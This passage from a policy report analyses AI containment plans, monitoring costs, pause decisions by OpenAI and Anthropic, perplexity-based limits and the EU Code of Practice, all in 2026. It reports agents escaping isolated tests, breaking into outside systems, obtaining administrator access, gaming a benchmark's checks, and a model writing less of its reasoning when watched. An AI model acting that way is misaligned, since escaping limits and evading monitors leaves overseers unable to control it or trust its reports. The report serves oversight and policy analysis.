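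The 30-minute rule also shifts the burden of proof. In late May, staff who had seen something odd would have had to convince others that it mattered. Under the new rule, the work stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. This applies precautionary activation to a single run, and fairly little work is lost as long as staff can restart the run later.

Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. The possible loss from a break-in can justify that expense. As a hypothetical example, suppose the tests use $1 million of computing power, so that monitoring adds $200,000. If a break-in would do $100 million of damage and monitoring would prevent half of such break-ins, monitoring is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during the tests is above 0.4 per cent. Few developers testing a model's ability to attack computers could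 be confident that the risk was lower than that.

False alarms create work that the 20 per cent does not include. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve a breach, and a monitor catches nine of those but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless tasks. Staff would receive about 109 alerts, of which about 100 would be false. At half an hour each, checking them would take every team on call about 55 hours. After a few dozen false alarms, people might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

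Some industries avoid this delay by automating the first response. Stock exchanges suspend trading automatically after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down when instruments detect dangerous conditions. OpenAI says that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In the example above, this would interrupt 100 harmless tasks to stop nine breaches. That is worthwhile if tasks can resume where they left off, but not if each interruption destroys days of training. A developer that wants automatic shutdown therefore has to make its work easy to restart, and it can do this long before the monitor is reliable enough to stop tasks without human approval.

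OpenAI is also trying to reduce the number of emergencies. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the July message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. This is a low-regret measure because it would make models more useful even if no agent ever tried to escape again. Containment is still necessary, because the training would have to work on nearly every agent to prevent an attack. In July, some agents refused to join the attack and a few sabotaged it, but the others carried on.

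### What a containment plan has to settle

OpenAI already had incident procedures when the agents first got online in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, includes a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting. Since the break-in, the company has been strengthening a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan with clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

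A containment plan sets out what a developer will do if a model acts outside its limits. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in advanced AI development, expects such a plan to cover three things, according to a summary in the business publication Inc. Russia. The plan should describe which access the developer will withdraw, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut the model down completely. The events of July suggest that it also needs to name who makes these decisions and set conditions for restarting the model.

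The trigger should be something that staff can recognise without first working out what the model intended. A good example is "An agent has reached the internet from a test that should have no internet access", which would have applied in late May. People could argue for weeks about whether "A model shows signs of serious misalignment" had been met, so it is a poor trigger. A developer might also act on a trend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the July model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on. That increase was a warning, even if no single attempt looked alarming. Staff have to measure such a trend with the same monitor throughout, because a better monitor also produces more flags.

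Warnings can also come from outside the company. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later, after an internal alert. A containment plan could require a developer to check its running agents as soon as anyone reports such an attack.

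When a model acts outside its limits, the developer has to withdraw the model's access, because fixing only the route it used may achieve little. In early July, OpenAI blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected service. It then resumed the tests, and agents found new routes. After 20 July it quarantined the research model's weights, a much stronger step because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw the agents might exploit. A plan could start with a broad restriction and relax it as investigators learn more. This is more disruptive when the problem turns out to be minor, but safer when nobody yet knows how far it extends.

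Someone must have the authority to impose these restrictions without first persuading the people whose project will stop. OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams together, which brings in people who understand the work. Disagreement between the teams could cause delay, so it matters that the default is to pause. The agent with the six-minute deadline took a message from another agent as permission to continue, so permission should come through a channel that agents cannot write to. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

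Some people, including investigators, will need to keep using the model. When OpenAI began moving Astra work to more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment research. Restricting a released model is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when agents based on it took part in the July attack, so a complete shutdown would have cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. Keeping the public version running was defensible because it had safeguards that the test version lacked. A plan can allow for such cases by restricting a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, and it should specify what evidence would justify withdrawing the model everywhere.

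Complete shutdown becomes urgent if agents may soon control the systems the developer would use to stop them. On 19 July, agents obtained administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual computers. A shutdown switch is unreliable if it runs on machines the agents can control, so the developer should keep it separate and use it early. Some damage can remain after the model is stopped. OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face and created a foothold in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. The plan therefore has to list whom to notify and make someone responsible for helping those affected find what the agents left behind.

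Restarting is a separate decision, and OpenAI made it too early at the beginning of July. It resumed testing after repairing the service but did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating and using the internet. A better rule would require staff, before a restart, to explain how the model exceeded its limits, confirm that monitoring covers the new run, and get approval from someone outside the project. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed workloads individually, which was slower but meant that one mistaken approval could not restart everything at once.

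A developer can plan all of this and still not be ready, as OpenAI found in September when its automatic stop failed. Regular drills, preferably with harmless agents that imitate an escape, would reveal such faults in advance. They would also test whether a junior employee's warning reaches the person who can stop the run, which was the weak point in May.

### Guidelight's assessment

In August 2026, Guidelight examined what Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had made public about containment. Inc. Russia reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already gained unintended internet access during security tests and broken into outside systems.

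Guidelight judged the companies on six practices from its standard for controlling AI systems. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), these include recording and monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending work when flagged behaviour increases, and having independent parties check the controls. Guidelight also looked at whether the companies publish the results and have a containment plan.

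OpenAI received the highest score for its containment plan, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta received the lowest. OpenAI had repeatedly halted work, including training and internal use of its models, after security incidents and had described what had to happen before the work could restart. It lost points because it had not published a formal plan for future incidents. Guidelight pointed out that Anthropic's August risk report did not include restricting a model's deployment as a possible response to misalignment.

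The companies' replies, as the two outlets report them, left much of the uncertainty in place:

- OpenAI said that it has a process for restricting permissions, pausing workloads, limiting deployment or taking a model offline, and that it has used it.
- Google said that the assessment did not reflect all of its safety measures, but did not answer whether it has an unpublished containment plan.
- Meta declined to say whether it has an internal plan and referred to its existing system for assessing AI risks.
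- Anthropic said that if it detected a model trying to get around human control, it would assess the risk to decide whether containment was appropriate.

Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a minor incident, since not every odd action justifies a shutdown. But it leaves open what the model may do during the assessment. This matters because in July, OpenAI's agents took only a few days to get from a message board into another company's servers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule at least provides a default. Anthropic may have a similar rule that it has not published.

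The main limit of the assessment is that Guidelight used only public material, so a low score could mean that a company has no plan or that it keeps a good one private. Companies can also score higher after their failures become public. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked OpenAI's improved score to what the company disclosed after the Hugging Face incident. Using a procedure in a real emergency is good evidence that it exists, but a company that had never had such an emergency would struggle to produce equally convincing evidence, even if it was better prepared.

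An earlier review, from November 2025, supports the finding that companies publish little. In it, Future of Life Institute found no public control plan for either Anthropic or OpenAI. It noted that Anthropic had promised that, once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, it would explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals. That would be too late for incidents like the one in July, which involved models that no company has said had reached that level.

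Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep parts of a plan private. The agents in the July tests found ExploitGym's research paper and code online and changed their behaviour to satisfy the checks they expected it to make. A model that had read the exact conditions for a shutdown might similarly try to stay just short of meeting them. This is a reason to withhold the details of detection, but not to hide who can stop a model or who must approve a restart.

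Legal risk may matter more. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told reporters that a company that makes specific public promises and then breaks them could face lawsuits for false advertising. Vague promises are safer for the company but less useful to anyone checking whether it is prepared. Legislators may remove some of that choice, for example through the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. In the meantime, a company could publish the date and results of its last shutdown drill, including how long the model took to stop. By accurately reporting a past test, the company would avoid making a promise about the next emergency, and outsiders would learn more than they would from another general commitment.

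## Can a pause be kept ready as an emergency measure?

Pausing development means holding back the next model for weeks or months, sometimes before anyone has seen it do anything wrong. A containment plan lets a developer stop one model for just hours or days while staff find out what it did. A developer that pauses loses revenue and lets its rivals gain ground, so it is likely to put off the decision unless it has settled most of the details in advance.

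### What a pause needs

A developer first has to decide which work a pause would stop. Work on a frontier model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and continues with reinforcement learning, internal use and release. A company can stop any of these without stopping the others. Postponing a release protects the public from misuse, but not from a model that escapes during training. If companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use today's chatbots, as Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

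Someone also needs to be responsible for deciding to pause. An on-call engineer can stop a single run, but stopping a company's main project for six weeks takes someone who can overrule the people responsible for revenue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments. The officer still needs a rule about which findings justify refusing approval.

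During a pause, staff and computers need other work. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. It then began moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. If those people had spent the delay designing better experiments for the next run, they might have made up much of the lost time once that run started. Computers are easier to reassign, at least if the pause comes before a large run begins, because they can serve customers or run safety research.

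A pause without conditions for restarting will probably end when the company loses patience. OpenAI had fairly concrete conditions in August. By its own account, it used its pause to isolate its training systems, tighten network controls, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a test of what would satisfy it.

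Rivals are the hardest part to prepare for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over a US rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A company can therefore pause briefly on its own without losing its lead, but a long pause requires either a large lead or rivals who also stop.

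In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, argue that slowing AI down would delay medical and economic benefits, and that the risks it would guard against remain uncertain. They therefore recommend low-regret steps now, so that governments could slow the automation of AI research later if it proved dangerous. The same reasoning justifies building a classifier before a model needs one, but it is harder to apply here because much of the preparation consists of agreements with competitors.

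### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for stronger models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, if tests showed that a model was too risky, the company would not release it until it had enough protection in place. The promise also covered training. In its summary of the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic says that it kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

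That second version made the promise more flexible. The first policy had set a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. Reaching one level of autonomous ability now led to further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger protections. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

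Obsolete objected to the last of these changes in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. The company had recorded the change, so this was not a secret breach. But Obsolete fairly asked what a commitment is worth if the company that made it can revise it before it applies.

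In February 2026, the question reached the pause itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the most advanced models, the recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations alone. In place of the general promise, it set out three situations in an appendix on competitors:

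- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

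These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the most likely and most dangerous situation. The promise in the first case also ends as soon as Anthropic loses its lead, so a three-month lead could support a pause of roughly three months at most.

The appendix also changes what happens when Anthropic is uncertain. Under the policy that led to the ASL-3 activation, a model needed stronger protection unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. A delay now requires clear or strong evidence about Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. The appendix does not require it to stop if it is unsure.

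Anthropic softened this slightly in April 2026 by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of the three situations applied. It kept that sentence in version 3.4, which took effect in July. The company described the April changes as mostly clarifications. Staff can cite the addition in an argument about pausing, but an outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken it.

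Version 3.4 also contains a new definition of "highly capable", the term on which the first two commitments depend. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. In July it clarified that AI help does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

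Anthropic may already have crossed this line. *A machine without a Sabbath*, an opinion piece in The Times of Israel, reports that the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research. METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, had estimated that progress on benchmarks was about 1.9 times as fast as before. Even so, Anthropic's commitments probably did not require it to pause. Amodei says the company lacks a clear lead, and the second commitment applies only if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures.

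### Is a lone pause worth making?

Anthropic defends the change by calling the problem one of collective action, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote in February that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

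This argument holds only if one developer's pause raises the risk from the others by enough to outweigh the risk it removes. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if they go ahead without a safeguard. The combined risk is 4.9 per cent, and if one of them pauses it falls to 3.9 per cent. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from each of the other four to more than 1.25 per cent, perhaps because the careful company lost its influence over the industry's standards. That is conceivable if the company pauses for a year, but much harder to believe if it pauses for six weeks. The argument therefore better explains why Anthropic will not promise to stop indefinitely than why it withdrew the promise altogether.

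Withdrawing the promise also weakened Anthropic's incentive to finish its safeguards early, and its rivals can no longer count on it to hold back. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI also changed its framework in 2025, to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. If each company's promise depends on what the others do, a single careless developer can free them all from their promises.

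Other critics doubt that Anthropic would recognise the moment to stop. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, since fear of rivals would then be no reason to refuse. The question is useful because it would separate Amodei's objection about competition from his objection about the value of the technology, which he has so far made together.

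### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, for different reasons and at different stages of their work.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level | OpenAI moved the work to the new controls in stages |
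| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The incident and the early evidence about Astra | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| OpenAI's training and tool-using work with its most capable models, in September | An agent that got past internet controls | No announced date |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September | Worse results in safety tests | OpenAI called off the planned release |
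| Anthropic's pre-training of its next model, from November | No incident, according to the company | January at the earliest |

OpenAI's summer pauses overlapped, and on 18 August the company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reported that day that the two-week pause had been temporary but the largest run was still on hold. Unlike the two-week pause, the halt on 7 August covered only work that fell short of the controls OpenAI had just announced for Astra, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* explains. Staff could therefore see what they had to fix before continuing.

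The September pause is much harder to follow than the August one, because OpenAI disclosed less about how it ended. OpenAI had described the August restart in some detail. In September it said that it would restart when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it does not appear to have announced when it did. By November its monitoring covered every internal deployment with tools, which suggests that at least some of the work had resumed by then. It is unclear whether everything restarted together or which safeguard led to the restart.

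OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its annual developer conference. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. This shows that a test result was enough to stop a commercially important launch without anyone outside OpenAI having been harmed. The model was already finished, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would have stopped training it.

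In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The following month, Amodei acknowledged in his first essay on pacing that less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic too, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. Since these guardrails have already failed in smaller ways, they are a weak reason not to prepare a pause.

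On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and was replacing outside software with its own. Scripps News reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up, and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

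Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" before the announcement, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see pre-training begin. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blog's stronger complaint is that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue.

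The effect on the company's business is also unclear. Anthropic released updated versions of its leading models on 9 November, so customers had new products during the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's decision to hold its Mythos model back from February to June may be a better guide to the effect. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

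A pause that follows an incident may come after someone has already been harmed, and it tends to target the fault that caused the incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitoring, which was sensible but would do little about a different danger, such as a model that helps with biological weapons. A pause without an incident can address a wider range of problems and gives staff time to address them properly. But since no finding prompts it, outsiders can't predict when the company will pause again. The August threshold decisions fall between these two kinds of pause, because they followed test results and OpenAI had stated the threshold in advance.

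### Waiting periods and the power to block training

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can start as soon as the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. He says they cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

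The effect of a wait depends on how quickly models follow one another. Suppose a company trains a new model every 180 days and each one helps to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8 per cent, while waits of 60 and 90 days would lengthen it by up to 33 and 50 per cent. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. If automated research cut the cycle to 60 days, a 90-day wait could make it two and a half times as long. The rule would therefore slow progress most when progress was fastest, as an emergency measure against rapid self-improvement should.

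A fixed wait is simple to write into law but doesn't specify what researchers must learn before it ends. A company could do no safety work for 90 days and then carry on. Many experiments also serve both safety and capability. For example, better tools for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning could make the model both easier to monitor and more useful. Tech Trenches notes that during Anthropic's trial, the company itself decides which experiments count as safety work.

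Under Amodei's wider proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he prefers this to a cap on computing power, and that a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds. He proposes no values for them. A regulator could solve the problem of the careless rival, at least within one country, because no company would lose ground to domestic competitors by obeying. But the regulator would have the same difficulty as the companies in deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it would have to decide before the model was trained.

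Checking compliance would require people inside the companies. Amodei proposes outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. thezvi thinks the companies have let evaluators in but given them less than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can't confirm that a company is observing a waiting period unless they can see which experiments use a new model.

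### Perplexity and shared limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that depends on measured progress instead of a fixed date. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the fullest account of how he would measure that level.

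Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options every time. Lower values mean better predictions.

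Pachocki published OpenAI's results on code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company expects more major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a drop about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then 2.1, and the new abilities are expected at close to 2.0.

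Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it while a model is still training, before they have built the tools to bring out its abilities. It also changes gradually, so developers can see a limit approaching, whereas the evidence on Astra arrived within a few days. That warning would give them time to prepare safeguards or find other work for their staff.

Perplexity is much less suitable as the whole rule, and Pachocki himself lists several reasons. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity does not precisely indicate how well a model can carry out a task, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without any change in its perplexity. A company close to the limit could therefore keep its score steady and focus on improvements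 that don't affect it. This is presumably why he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

Pachocki also did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 was extrapolated from past results and is not a proposed limit. Sam Altman has backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, but no other developer appears to have agreed to it. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its own scores first, but this at least gave competitors something to compare with.

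Pachocki's milestone gives the pause a purpose that a waiting period lacks. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. There is good reason to want one because, according to Rodriguez, outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. But a milestone that depends on unsolved research could take years to reach. If the companies do not agree on what happens in the meantime, they will face growing pressure to lower the standard or leave the agreement.

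### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of safety-critical systems in other industries have long used safety cases. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which part of the argument would fail if a piece of evidence were wrong.

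A safety case for training would have to cover a model that does not fully exist yet. OpenAI could argue that a run was safe because the model would probably stay below a certain level of ability, its environment was isolated, monitors would catch an escape, and staff could stop it in time. The events of 2026 give a reviewer reasons to question each of these claims. Agents broke out of isolated environments in July, and an automatic stop failed in September. The company would also have to say when during training it would update the argument, since evidence about an early version may not hold for a later one.

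A safety case used this way would make stopping the default for a whole training run, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule already does for a single alarm. Anthropic asks for a similar argument in its industry recommendations, but warns that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. An independent reviewer with the authority to reject a weak case would reduce that problem and keep developers from being the only judges of their own cases.

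### Could anyone enforce a longer pause?

A much more drastic proposal would build the pause into hardware. In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested halting production of chips that can train new frontier models and instead making chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They envisage a pause of about ten years, during which people could keep using current AI systems.

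This plan would make cheating harder than a promise does, because a company that changed its mind would lack the equipment to restart. It relies on a few firms' dominance of the supply of advanced chips. But many chips that can train models already exist, and governments would have to control those as well. The long lead time also makes the plan unsuitable for a sudden emergency, unless governments begin the work years in advance.

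Political support for even modest versions is uncertain. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called it a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to hold back Chinese development. The companies can coordinate more freely among themselves, but the two governments control whether a limit would bind everyone who matters.

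### Does the option survive without a promise?

The pauses of 2026 show that a developer can stop important work despite competition and without a binding promise to do so. Nine months after withdrawing its general commitment, Anthropic delayed a model. OpenAI held back its largest run even though rivals could have gained from the delay.

But a promise matters most when the company would prefer not to keep it. In the earlier activation example, a company that would bear 5 per cent of the harm had no financial reason to act until the chance of danger reached 40 per cent, although acting was worthwhile for society as a whole at 2 per cent. The same gap between the company's interest and society's applies to pauses. Voluntary pauses can show that companies sometimes stop at the upper end of that range, or out of concern for others, but they are little guide to what companies would do at 10 or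 20 per cent.

This may also explain why so many of the pauses followed incidents. After a public break-in, a second one could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so the company would bear more of the harm. OpenAI had stronger reasons to stop in August than in May, when only its own staff could see the warning signs. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a company will act without such pressure, though it came when public concern about AI safety was intense.

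No company paused in the situation that led Anthropic to withdraw its older promise. The pauses lasted weeks, except for the longer delay to Mythos, and no company was overtaken by a less careful rival while it waited. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it in that situation, so it is hard to say how much protection was lost. A company that can rewrite a promise whenever it becomes difficult to keep is not very tightly bound by it, but it at least has to announce the change and face the criticism.

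Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's current measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Observers could still learn more from the decision in January than from the delay itself. If Anthropic published the security and alignment standard the next model had to meet, and let an outside evaluator confirm the result, they would learn whether the company was willing to keep waiting after missing its own target date.

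## What do laws and governments require to be kept ready?

A company cannot withdraw a law as it can its own promise. How much protection a law adds depends on whether it requires a developer to write a plan, keep a working safeguard, or report an incident afterwards. Most of the rules now in force require a plan and a report. Legislators have required working safeguards less often, perhaps because a regulator can check a plan by reading it but needs engineers and access to test a shutdown switch.

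### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

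Of the rules in force, the Code comes closest to requiring standby measures. For each major risk, a company must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what models can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

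To make this forecast, the company must write down something close to *h*, the monthly chance of crossing a threshold. Suppose it reports a 30 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within six months. That is about 5.8 per cent a month, and readiness would be worth about $32 million a month using the figures from the earlier example. A regulator could reasonably ask a company spending much less than that to explain why.

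However, the Code requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for future tiers, not an estimate of how long they would take to build. A company can therefore comply without having built any of the safeguards for the next tier. If it forecasts reaching that tier in six months, a regulator can't tell whether the safeguards will be ready in time without knowing whether they take two months or 18 to build. Requiring a lead time for each planned safeguard would fix much of this with little extra work.

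The Code is stricter about the tier a model has already reached. A company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before continuing. Its safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them. These provisions require measures that work, though the company is the first to judge whether they do.

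That judgement must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, safeguards that someone gets around, and improvements in the model after testing. The Code does not set the margin's size. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer and later replaced it with informal estimates. The Code would apparently allow either if the company could justify it.

Companies also choose "trigger points" for lighter tests between full assessments. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, lists time, computing power used in training, stage of development, and the tools available to a model among the possible triggers. A trigger based on tools would suit the problem OpenAI had in July 2026. A company could require a new test whenever a model can first run code or reach a network, without guessing beforehand how capable it is.

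Before releasing a model, the company gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, a report on the model's risks. It normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. The report has to state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This is a good way to make the company decide what evidence would count against its case before that evidence appears.

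The Code touches on upkeep by requiring management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power. But the Code sets no minimum for these resources, so until a neglected safeguard failed, a regulator would have trouble proving that it was underfunded.

### Incident deadlines

When a model contributes to a serious incident, the Code gives a company between two and 15 days to send a first report:

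- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights

The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a report within five days would have been due by 25 July, almost two weeks after the break-in. The deadline might have been earlier, because under the Code companies should review media reports and other outside sources for signs of incidents, and Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July.

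The warning signs in late May would have been harder to fit into these rules. Under the Code, companies are to consider near misses when they reassess their models and to include patterns of near misses in reports on later incidents. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself, so a company could follow the rules without telling the regulator about the events that gave the most time to act.

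Incident reporting depends on a measure that is already working when the incident happens. Samwald and colleagues point out that the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company discovers an incident. The Code therefore requires companies to have processes for tracking this information from the start. A developer that does not monitor its test runs cannot reconstruct what its agents did, and may never learn that it had an incident to report.

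In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

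### Can Brussels order a model off the market?

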